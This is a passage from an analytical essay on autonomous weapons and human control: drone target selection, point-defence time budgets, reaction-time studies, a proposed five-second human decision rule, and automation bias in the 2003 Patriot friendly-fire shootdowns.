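A module that hits its target half the time would pass half of its trials, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass 78%. Six passes out of seven suggest that the technology generally works, but not that any one product hits 80% of the time. The published criteria also cover only a single vehicle. A trial with an ambulance and a bus on the same track would have shown more about which vehicles the guidance does not target.

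A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones gives a similar figure for the Hornet, one of the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys. It puts the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian channel has little reason to overstate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but it can count only the attacks it hears about.

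Hit rates are hardest to measure under jamming, because a pilot who has lost the video doesn't see the impact. The crew needs another drone nearby to learn what the first one hit. Even an accurate hit rate would not show how many of the attacks a pilot with a working link would have called off.

### When software selects the target

Most Ukrainian strikes still seem to start with an operator choosing the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th regiment, said in August 2026 that all systems in the field kept a human in the loop to a significant degree. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described pilots who flew by hand until the last stretch.

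Accounts of the Hornet differ on how much it relies on its operator. Zhluktenko describes a drone that stays in contact with its operator through a Starlink terminal and uses target lock when a steep dive breaks the connection. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets that they find there (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Both descriptions may be accurate if crews can choose between two modes.

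The difference matters because it determines how old the last human judgement is when the weapon strikes. With terminal guidance, the operator chose a particular vehicle less than a minute earlier. A 100-mile flight at 160 km/h takes about an hour. If the crew chose only an area before that flight, nobody has judged the particular vehicle that the drone hits.

Fully autonomous attacks have also taken place. A Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they killed two Russian soldiers and calls the test a one-off. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that the country has since tried an autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

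The best-documented Russian case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the New York Times investigation. Operators launched a Molniya drone towards a petrol station and left the exact aim point to software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three.

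Investigators had unusually good evidence of autonomy. The drones in the group emitted no radio traffic, and the modules recovered from the attack were unencrypted, so investigators could read the code listing the kinds of object to attack. However, Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The evidence for autonomy is therefore stronger for the group than for that drone, and most of it comes from Ukrainian officials.

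Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. However, a person chose the petrol station, so the software chose only among objects there. The immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to fly around a building, and the software may have recognised the tanks correctly. A pilot with live video might have seen the wall in time, but could then have continued to the petrol station, the operators' intended target.

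The city has since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Defenders can disguise likely targets when they know what class of object a weapon searches for.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance can mean navigation alone, so the Kyiv attack does not by itself show that software chose the targets.

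### The Harpy and the dispute over Libya

The Harpy, an Israeli munition, searches for targets as part of its normal operation, whether or not a communications link has been lost. It circles over a wide area, detects enemy radar transmissions and dives onto the radars. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, explains that the last human decision is therefore the launch, and that nobody judges the individual target.

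The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputed this. It told Saxon by email that there was "always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes" and that no current system had the loitering mode. Its own brochure described a weapon that "operates autonomously" and loiters for many hours, attacking the radars it detects. The first claim could fit the brochure if the company was counting the person who sets the target type and area before launch, but that person is not in the loop because they do not approve each attack.

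The Harpy is a hard case because its task, attacking radars, is so narrow. Civilian equipment rarely transmits in the same patterns as air-defence radars, so a radar signal is a fairly good sign of a military target, whereas an army lorry can look much like a civilian one. But the signal doesn't show who is nearby, and a radar may stand beside a clinic. An enemy can also set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy or switch the real radar off. This may save the radar, but it also helps the attacker, because a radar that is off can't guide missiles.

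What happened in Libya is disputed. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting the year before, when forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted down the troops and their convoys. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

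The panel did not report that an autonomous drone had killed anyone, although many news reports treated the incident as the first such killing. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, and it gave no evidence of the mode in which the drones had attacked. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command. Because the Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control, finding its wreckage would not show whether it had attacked autonomously. The panel offered nothing comparable to the readable code and radio silence that investigators had in Zaporizhzhia. Its account is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but weak evidence that one killed anyone on its own.

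### The argument for acting without a link

The case for letting a weapon attack after contact ends has four premises:

1. Contact will fail where it matters.
2. Nobody can maintain it there at an acceptable cost.
3. Stopping is worse than acting unsupervised.
4. The machine is reliable enough within its task.

The first premise is well supported for the end of an attack, when jammers and the radio horizon both disrupt the link. Zhluktenko says operators often lose the signal before impact. The premise is less well supported for the whole flight, because most jamming is local or temporary.

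Whether the second premise holds depends on the weapon. A $70 module is far cheaper than a long fibre-optic cable, and no cable reaches a convoy 150 miles away. The premise looks right for cheap drones used in large numbers, but weaker for an air force with a few expensive aircraft, which could afford relays and spare links for each of them.

The third premise requires a comparison. Suppose an unsupervised weapon has a probability *p* of hitting the intended target, which is worth *V*, and a probability *q* of harming the wrong people, which does harm *H*. If stopping gains and loses nothing, acting is better only when

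*pV* > *qH*

If *p* is 80% and *q* is 1%, the target has to be worth at least an eightieth of the harm, or at least a quarter if *q* is 20%. Limits on where and how long a weapon may search can reduce *q*. Using the formula also means accepting that a useful hit can make up for a wrongful death, which many people would reject.

The consequences of abandoning an attack when contact is lost depend on the mission. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes autonomy under jamming as the difference between a platform that continues its mission and one that "goes inert". Going inert may be acceptable for a drone sent to attack a supply lorry, because the army loses a cheap aircraft and can try again the next day. But if an anti-radar weapon goes inert, pilots who were relying on it may fly into missile fire the same night.

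Whether the fourth premise holds depends largely on what the task includes. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people from weapons that become autonomous only as a fallback when the link fails. For both, they argue, the concerns are mostly about reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. They question whether the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was trained sufficiently. Its developers used more than 800,000 images, which would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since successive frames of a film are nearly identical and 800,000 varied photographs would contain much more information. The images' resemblance to the battlefield matters more than their number.

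A system can fail in conditions that differ from its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Maven, a US military image-recognition system trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It performed poorly in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own may develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

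Air combat is an easier task for software than attacking a target on a road because the sky contains fewer things to confuse with the target, although friendly aircraft are among them. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor whose operator selects an incoming attack drone with a click. Software then flies the interceptor to the drone and guides the final approach.

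Together, the four premises make a good case for terminal guidance against a target an operator has just identified, but a weaker one for weapons that search for targets on roads or in towns, because *q* is unknown there and could be large.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that denied communications are the strongest operational reason for autonomy, but it objects to the argument as a whole. It argues that if nobody can recall a weapon, nobody can stop its mistakes, so the same facts support both the case for autonomy and the case against it.

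The objection is persuasive because the first and fourth premises are connected. An enemy that jams the approaches to a depot will probably also camouflage it and set out decoys. Tests on a range and strikes with a working link are therefore likely to overstate how reliable the weapon is where it has to act alone. Jamming also cuts off the video that would have revealed mistakes, so developers have less evidence about the attacks they most need to study.

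The objection applies with much less force to terminal guidance, because an operator has looked at the target within the last minute. The group's proposed remedy would also affect the two kinds of weapon differently. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for time-critical defences. An operator could take those five seconds before marking a lorry from a kilometre away. But when a weapon searches out of contact, the operator has no picture to judge and no means of sending an order. The rule would in effect ban such weapons unless a commander used the proposal's waiver. Commanders would have most reason to use it in heavily jammed areas.

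## When the response must come faster than a person can judge

Point defence is the short-range defence of a ship, vehicle or site against incoming weapons. Even with a perfect communications link, the operator may have too little time to judge. The time available depends on how far away the sensors first detect the weapon, how fast it flies and how long the defence itself needs to respond.

### A time budget for a ship

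An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon for most of its flight, where even a very powerful ship's radar can't detect it. The distance in kilometres at which it first appears depends on the heights of the radar antenna and the missile, in metres:

*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

The radio-horizon formula also applies here, with a second term because both the antenna and the missile are above the surface. An antenna at 20 metres can detect a missile at 5 metres from about 28 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds.

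The crew can't spend all of that time on judgement. The radar needs several sweeps to tell a missile from a wave or a bird and to work out its course. An interceptor then has to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance. If the missile flies at speed *v* and the interceptor at speed *u*, the crew wants to hit the missile at distance *r*, and detection and tracking take *t* seconds, the time available to a person is

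*A* = (*d* − *r*)/*v* − *t* − *r*/*u*

The person can give approval only if *A* is longer than *J*, the time they take to judge. The table uses three invented figures: an average interceptor speed of 900 metres per second, an interception 5 km from the ship, and 5 seconds for detection and tracking.

| Time remaining | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 31 s |
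| From the horizon to the interception point | 75 s | 25 s |
| After detection and tracking | 70 s | 20 s |
| After the interceptor's flight | 65 s | 15 s |

Against the fast missile, the crew has about as much time as a Patriot crew has for its veto, but only for the first shot. If the interceptor misses at 5 km, the missile reaches the 2 km mark 3.3 seconds later. A second interceptor needs 2.2 seconds to get there, so the crew has 1.1 seconds to notice the miss and fire again. A crew that wants a second shot has to authorise both at the start.

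A higher radar can detect a missile sooner, which gives the crew more time to respond. An antenna at 40 metres would add about 8 seconds against the fast missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect it 235 km away, more than four minutes before impact. A ship with an aircraft overhead may therefore have time for a human decision that it would not have alone, so for some navies the obstacle to human judgment is the cost of the aircraft.

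At shorter ranges, nothing gives a person much more time to judge. A missile at 900 metres per second covers the last 2 km in about 2 seconds. A soldier's rocket travelling at 300 metres per second reaches a vehicle 100 metres away in a third of a second.

### What the machine does and what the crew decides

Warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun, to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. The U.S. Navy says the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages these missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic and which sectors it may fire into, and can order it to hold fire. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Phalanx also has a manual override.

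The override does little good once the gun is firing. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from the gun's manufacturer, gives a top rate of 4,500 shots a minute. At that rate, if an operator realises that the target is a friendly helicopter and takes one second to stop the gun, it fires 75 rounds in that second.

Operators of the same gun have time to judge slower targets. *Last line of defense*, published by Phalanx's maker, RTX, describes a version with control stations where operators can track and identify targets by eye before engaging them. A speedboat at 20 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover the last 2 km, which is long enough for an operator to look at it and perhaps hail it.

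Aegis, the US Navy system that connects a ship's radars to its longer-range interceptors, has several modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement and a person fires. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires automatically at any track that meets criteria the crew entered in advance, such as speed, height and direction. A fire inhibit switch blocks all launches. Errors also occur when people make the decision, as in 1988, when the crew of an Aegis cruiser chose to fire on Iran Air 655.

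The US Army uses a land version of Phalanx against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. These leave more time than their reputation suggests. Without air resistance, a bomb that leaves the tube at 45 degrees and lands *R* metres away is in the air for

*T* = √(2*R*/*g*)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At a range of 4 km, that makes 29 seconds. If tracking takes 5 of them and the gun needs the last 5, an operator has 19 seconds to check that no friendly aircraft is in the way. RTX says that an infrared sensor on the gun helps crews on land to identify and confirm incoming threats.

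Trophy, an Israeli system for armoured vehicles, works on a much shorter timescale. Its radars detect an incoming rocket, its computer calculates whether the rocket will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. The crew mainly decides whether to have the system switched on, for instance while their own infantry are walking beside the vehicle.

In the automatic modes of all these systems, people decide how to treat a class of objects in a given area and period, and the computer classifies each object as belonging to that class or not. If it misclassifies an object at close range, nobody has time to correct the error.

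In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that automation has made human control of specific targeting decisions meaningless. In their account, operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". The study is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often, because the four systems it examines in detail had all shot down aircraft by mistake. A sample of failures leaves out cases where an operator stopped a wrong engagement. The argument also fits Patriot better than Trophy. Automation in a Patriot battery took over judgements that officers used to make, but tank crews were not making careful decisions about rockets in mid-air before Trophy, so Trophy did not replace human judgement.

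### Saturation attacks

In a saturation attack, an enemy sends so many weapons at once that the defence can't deal with them all in time. If eight missiles arrive over 60 seconds and one operator judges them in turn, the operator has 7.5 seconds for each. An operator who takes 8 seconds per judgement falls half a second further behind with every missile and reaches the eighth 3.5 seconds late, a delay the crew might survive.

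The problem is worse if all eight missiles cross the horizon together. Under the assumptions in the table, a crew facing missiles at 300 metres per second has 65 seconds and needs 64 to judge all eight. At 900 metres per second, the crew has 15 seconds. The operator judges the first missile in time, finishes judging the second about a second too late, and never gets to the other six.

More operators would help, but someone would then have to divide the incoming missiles among them, which also takes time. A commander can instead approve firing on the whole group with one decision. That works when everything coming from a given direction is hostile, but if a friendly aircraft is returning on the same bearing, the approval covers it too.

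An automated gun can also run out of ammunition. The Phalanx magazine holds 1,550 rounds. If the gun fires at its top rate while a missile at 900 metres per second covers the last 2 km, it uses about 167 rounds, so a full magazine is enough for nine missiles. A missile at 300 metres per second takes three times as long to arrive and could use up 500 rounds. These are upper limits on the rounds used, because the gun stops early if it destroys the target. Automation lets a defence handle more missiles, but a large enough attack can still exhaust the magazine.

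The threat of saturation affects supervision even when no attack comes. A crew that waits for the eighth missile before switching to automatic mode has waited too long, so a cautious captain will switch early. The ship may then spend whole days in automatic mode while many friendly aircraft are nearby and no one is attacking.

### How fast people react and how fast they understand

People respond fastest when they have nothing to decide. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a black-and-white target flashed on a screen, which happened every one to two seconds. They took 231 milliseconds on average, including about 18 milliseconds of equipment delay. A tank gunner who reacted that fast to the rocket fired from 100 metres would press the button with a tenth of a second left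 for the defence to work.

A simple choice more than doubles reaction time. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,466 adults pressed one button for a blue P and another for any other letter. They took 550 milliseconds on average and pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time, in a test that sped up as they answered correctly. They also took about 50 milliseconds longer to reject a letter that shared the P's colour or shape than one that shared neither. Air-defence operators face a harder version of this task, because the tracks that most need a second look are the friendly ones that resemble an enemy.

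People usually take longer to choose when they have more options. Under Hick's law, choice time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that the effect disappears in well-trained people. Training can therefore help a crew choose the right button faster, provided they have already identified the situation.

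People need seconds to understand a situation, and the best measurements of this come from research on drivers who take over from automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the cars on an overhead plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

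People needed different amounts of time to judge different aspects of the traffic. They placed cars in the correct lane about as well after 3 seconds of viewing as after 20. Their counts of the cars stopped improving noticeably at about 7 seconds, and their judgments of the cars' positions at about 12. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Speed comes last because viewers have to find the cars before they can watch how they move. Drivers also need to know relative speed to foresee what will happen next.

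The volunteers who said they had too little time did not reliably do worse, so an operator's feeling of having had enough time is weak evidence that the time was sufficient.

In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the scene-rebuilding experiment with 32 people and also asked them to decide whether to leave the car alone, brake, or swerve left or right. With clips of 3 to 9 seconds, people chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard but only 75 to 80% of the time when a stationary car blocked their lane. Within that range, longer clips made little difference to decisions about the hazard, probably because the cars that blocked an escape route became obvious only at the end of the clip. With one-second clips, decisions were poor with or without a hazard. By the end of these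 clips, only 10% of people were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard ahead, compared with 48% if there was none.

Some people chose correctly without being able to rebuild the scene. Of those who correctly swerved right, 31% later failed to place a car in the left lane, where one had been blocking the way. The times from the rebuilding task may therefore overstate how long people need to make a quick decision.

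Studies that measure only when a driver acts give shorter times. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average across one set of 520 cases from the literature was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds, because a driver who has taken the wheel still needs time to respond appropriately. In the studies that reported both figures, the recommended warning exceeded the average takeover time by 6 seconds.

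The average response time can also be within the limit when some operators are too slow. If eight operators in ten need 2 seconds and the other two need 6, the average is 2.8 seconds, but two in ten would miss a 5-second limit. Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times are skewed this way, with a long tail of slow responses.

### From drivers to weapon operators

Drivers in these experiments often start out reading or playing a game, while a weapon operator is supposed to be watching the screen. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) notes that early recommendations of 3 to 5 seconds came from expert drivers who were just waiting to take over. A crew that expects an attack within the minute may resemble those experts, but a crew in the ninth hour of a quiet watch is probably more like the driver playing a game.

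An operator also has help that a driver lacks. A console can show a track's speed and course as numbers, so the operator does not have to spend 20 seconds estimating them. After deciding, the operator may only have to flip a single switch rather than carry out a swerve.

Other differences make the operator's task harder. A driver can see that the object ahead is a car, while an operator sees a radar symbol that doesn't resemble the aircraft and that an enemy may have tried to make misleading. To establish whether the aircraft is friendly, the operator may have to question it electronically or call another unit, and either way needs a reply. None of the driving experiments includes a step like that.

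People who supervise driverless cars from a control room are a closer comparison. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* suggests that they too would perceive a scene quickly but take longer to understand what others in it are doing. This is plausible, but the paper relies on the same driver studies, so it adds little independent evidence.

Takeover times measured in cars don't transfer well to weapons, but weapon operators, like drivers, can probably press a button long before they understand the scene. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning, most safely with 7, and with the best awareness at 16 to 30. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also warns that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer. If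 a test records only how fast a crew responds, a crew that acts before it understands the scene would score well.

### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision. Commanders could extend this, for example where there are many civilians. The group accepts that this time is useless without training, a clear display and a command culture that expects operators to question the machine.

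Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the five-second figure, which falls between a lower bound of about 3 seconds and an upper bound of about 10. In less than about 3 seconds, it argues, people can't build even minimal situational awareness. Their understanding improves until about 7 seconds, after which extra time helps less. The upper bound comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat.

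The lower figures rest largely on the 2017 motorway experiment, which supports them only loosely. No one in it watched a clip longer than 3 but shorter than 7 seconds, so it can't show how much people understand after five. The seven-second figure holds for counting cars but not for judging their speeds. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single warning time suits every situation, because people need more or less time depending on how complex the traffic is.

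The upper bound has a different flaw: the combat research doesn't show that ten seconds of thought would do harm. Identification got worse in that research when position reports were about ten seconds out of date, but information doesn't go out of date during a pause if the screen keeps updating. The finding is a reason to send position reports faster.

Five seconds is therefore a political choice within a plausible range, and Congress could choose eight seconds on much the same evidence. That doesn't make five seconds a bad rule, since speed limits are also round numbers.

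The group says that the rule would make human approval the norm. But a weapon could give a person five seconds without requiring approval, by announcing its target and then firing unless somebody objected in that time. The wording of the law would also need to specify what happens when the operator doesn't answer.

The exempt defences include Trophy and the counter-rocket guns, and US weapons policy also makes allowances for some defensive systems. A commander who used the waiver would have to notify Congress. The exemption is unavoidable for Trophy but broader than necessary for mortar defence, where a bomb that flies for 29 seconds may leave time for a five-second check.

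A more serious problem is that the exemption depends on how the computer classifies its target. The group cites a Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds. The battery had classified the jet as an incoming missile. A rule that exempts missile interception might not have applied to the accident the group uses to justify it. A better exemption would depend on where the system is and what else is flying there. A ship alone at sea under missile attack could fire at once, while a battery beside a friendly air corridor would have to wait whenever time allowed.

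Critics can object that an enemy without the delay would gain an advantage. The group concedes this if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. It replies that American systems already operate with delays from slow networks, and that even Aegis and Patriot leave a few seconds for human supervision. The first point is weak because a new delay would add to the existing ones. The second undermines the proposal because a window in the "low single-digit seconds" is shorter than the five seconds the group considers the minimum for judgement.

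A better reply is that how much a five-second delay matters depends on what the target can do in that time. A lorry at 60 km/h moves 83 metres, which a guided weapon can correct for. Five seconds adds only about 0.14% to an hour-long drone flight. But if two armed vehicles come round a corner and detect each other at the same moment, the one that waits five seconds will probably be destroyed. The objection holds for such duels but not for most planned strikes, so it is a stronger argument for a waiver in close combat than for rejecting the rule.

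Others may object that five seconds is too short. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers in a simulator received 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' warning before a hidden hazard appeared. Lu and colleagues report that the drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout. In another simulator experiment, drivers with 4 seconds' warning looked at 29% of hidden hazards, and drivers with 6 seconds' warning looked at 47%. On that evidence, someone who looks at the screen only when the alarm sounds will miss a great deal in five seconds.

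The rule works better when the operator has already been following the target. The five seconds start when the machine recommends an engagement, and an operator who has watched a vehicle for ten minutes may need only one or two seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. If the operator has never seen the target, five seconds allows a glance at the picture and little checking. The minimum could therefore start when the operator first sees the evidence, and be longer for new targets.

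### Physical deadlines and chosen ones

Moving from approval to veto gives the operator little extra time, although commanders sometimes describe it as a way to keep a person involved when time is short. The operator has to perceive and understand the same track whether deciding to fire or to stop. The main gain comes from interceptors that accept an abort command in flight, which in the table's example would extend the 15 seconds against the fast missile to about 20. Shells from a gun can't be recalled. Without an in-flight abort, the move to veto only changes what happens by default when the operator is too slow.

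In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer active consent to a veto because it keeps the operator engaged. They make an exception for situations where the available time is close to zero, and they worry about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Under the table's assumptions, a missile that crossed the ship's horizon at wave height and 1,700 metres per second would leave less than 3 seconds for judgement. Hypersonic weapons normally fly much higher, where radar can detect them from further away, so the operator may have more time. The essay comes from a contractor that designs military interfaces and reports no experiment, but its exception is sound because consent is useless if the operator can't give it before the missile arrives.

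In all these defensive cases, the time available to respond depends on the incoming weapon. A crew can calculate that time and show that a person cannot approve each shot against a rocket fired from 100 metres away, or against eight fast missiles at once. The crew can also show that one slow missile, or one mortar bomb on a long arc, may leave time for a person to decide. A navy that runs its defences in automatic mode against these slower threats does so by choice, perhaps for good reasons such as tired crews or fear of a larger attack to follow.

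Attacks on people, vehicles and boats seldom have a deadline of that kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a naval officer whose computer recommends a strike on a fast attack craft closing on an aircraft carrier. The officer has time to read the computer's 94% confidence score but not to question it. If the craft is 10 km away and moves at 20 metres per second, it will take more than eight minutes to arrive. If it carries missiles, the deadline is when it launches them, which nobody on the carrier can know in advance. If the launch is equally likely at any time in those eight minutes, waiting five seconds adds about a 1% chance of being too late. The officer might accept that risk to find out whether the boat belongs to a fishing fleet.

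That calculation assumes an enemy who takes minutes to act. If the craft also carried software that fired as soon as it detected the carrier, the launch would probably come in the first few seconds, and the officer's five-second pause would be far more dangerous. When both sides give up human approval to act faster, each leaves the other too little time for a person to decide.

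## Inattention, over-reliance and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator with a working link, a veto and enough time can still fail to stop a mistake. They may not be paying attention, they may believe the machine when it is wrong, or they may have lost the skill to spot its errors. All of these problems appeared in the US Army's Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

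### Watching for something rare

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The classic experiment, which the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, grew out of the Royal Air Force's worry that radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second. About 12 times every half-hour the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each half-hour after that.

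Most of the decline therefore came early. Hawley and colleagues warn air-defence officers that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani measured how well people detected signals of different strengths as a watch went on. People became more reluctant to report a signal, worse at telling signals from noise, and more prone to lapses in which they missed even obvious signals. A louder alarm might help with the lapses, but it would not help an operator judge whether the alarm was right.

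A Patriot crew has threats to detect much less often than Mackworth's volunteers, who had a signal every two and a half minutes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 American and allied Patriot units in the 2003 war. It also counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that, over 30 days, threatened the areas those units defended. That averages one missile per unit every 200 days, although some units were much more exposed than others.

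The computer helps the crew by marking suspected missiles on the screen, but it is hard for them to go from doing almost nothing to making a life-or-death judgement. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Too little work can therefore damage supervision as much as too much. Designers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but people can do this without thinking about what they write, as Hawley and colleagues point out. Giving operators part of the real task is a better remedy. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people did better when control alternated between them and the machine than when the division of work was fixed.

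### Believing the machine

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both inattention and over-reliance in a 1999 experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and half also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to report an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students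 followed it about 65% of the time.

The students had little training and nothing at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to a missile crew. But the information they needed was in front of them, and the students without the computer used that information. Displaying evidence beside a recommendation therefore does not ensure that anyone will check the evidence.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too wary of it, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The researchers did not control how much participants knew about AI, so some other difference between the groups may explain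 the result. If knowledge is the cause, a short course on AI could make operators more prone to over-reliance.

Better machines can make over-reliance worse. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that the more reliable the automation, the greater the harm when it fails. An operator who has checked a thousand correct labels has good reason to think checking the next one is a waste of time.

### Losing the skill to step in

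People who stop doing a job gradually get worse at it. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and it crashed into the Atlantic. According to Kahn and colleagues, a flood of warnings made the problem hard to recognise, and the accident raised concern that automation had worn down pilots' skills. The case can't show how much the warnings and any loss of skill each contributed.

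To find out which skills fade with automation, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in a 2014 study and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and handling the controls, but these skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The equivalent in a missile crew would be an operator who still works the console quickly but has become poor at judging whether a track makes sense.

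Many Patriot operators had little skill to begin with. According to Hawley, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Older air-defence systems had required operators to do more by hand, and veterans of those systems could draw on what they had learned. Operators who start on an automated system have to get that knowledge from training.

### The Tornado

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works in lower, busier skies, and the Army's original guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes of reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident in the system.

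On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. They received no reply and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

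The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that coincided. The jet's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about nearby air traffic. Its computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

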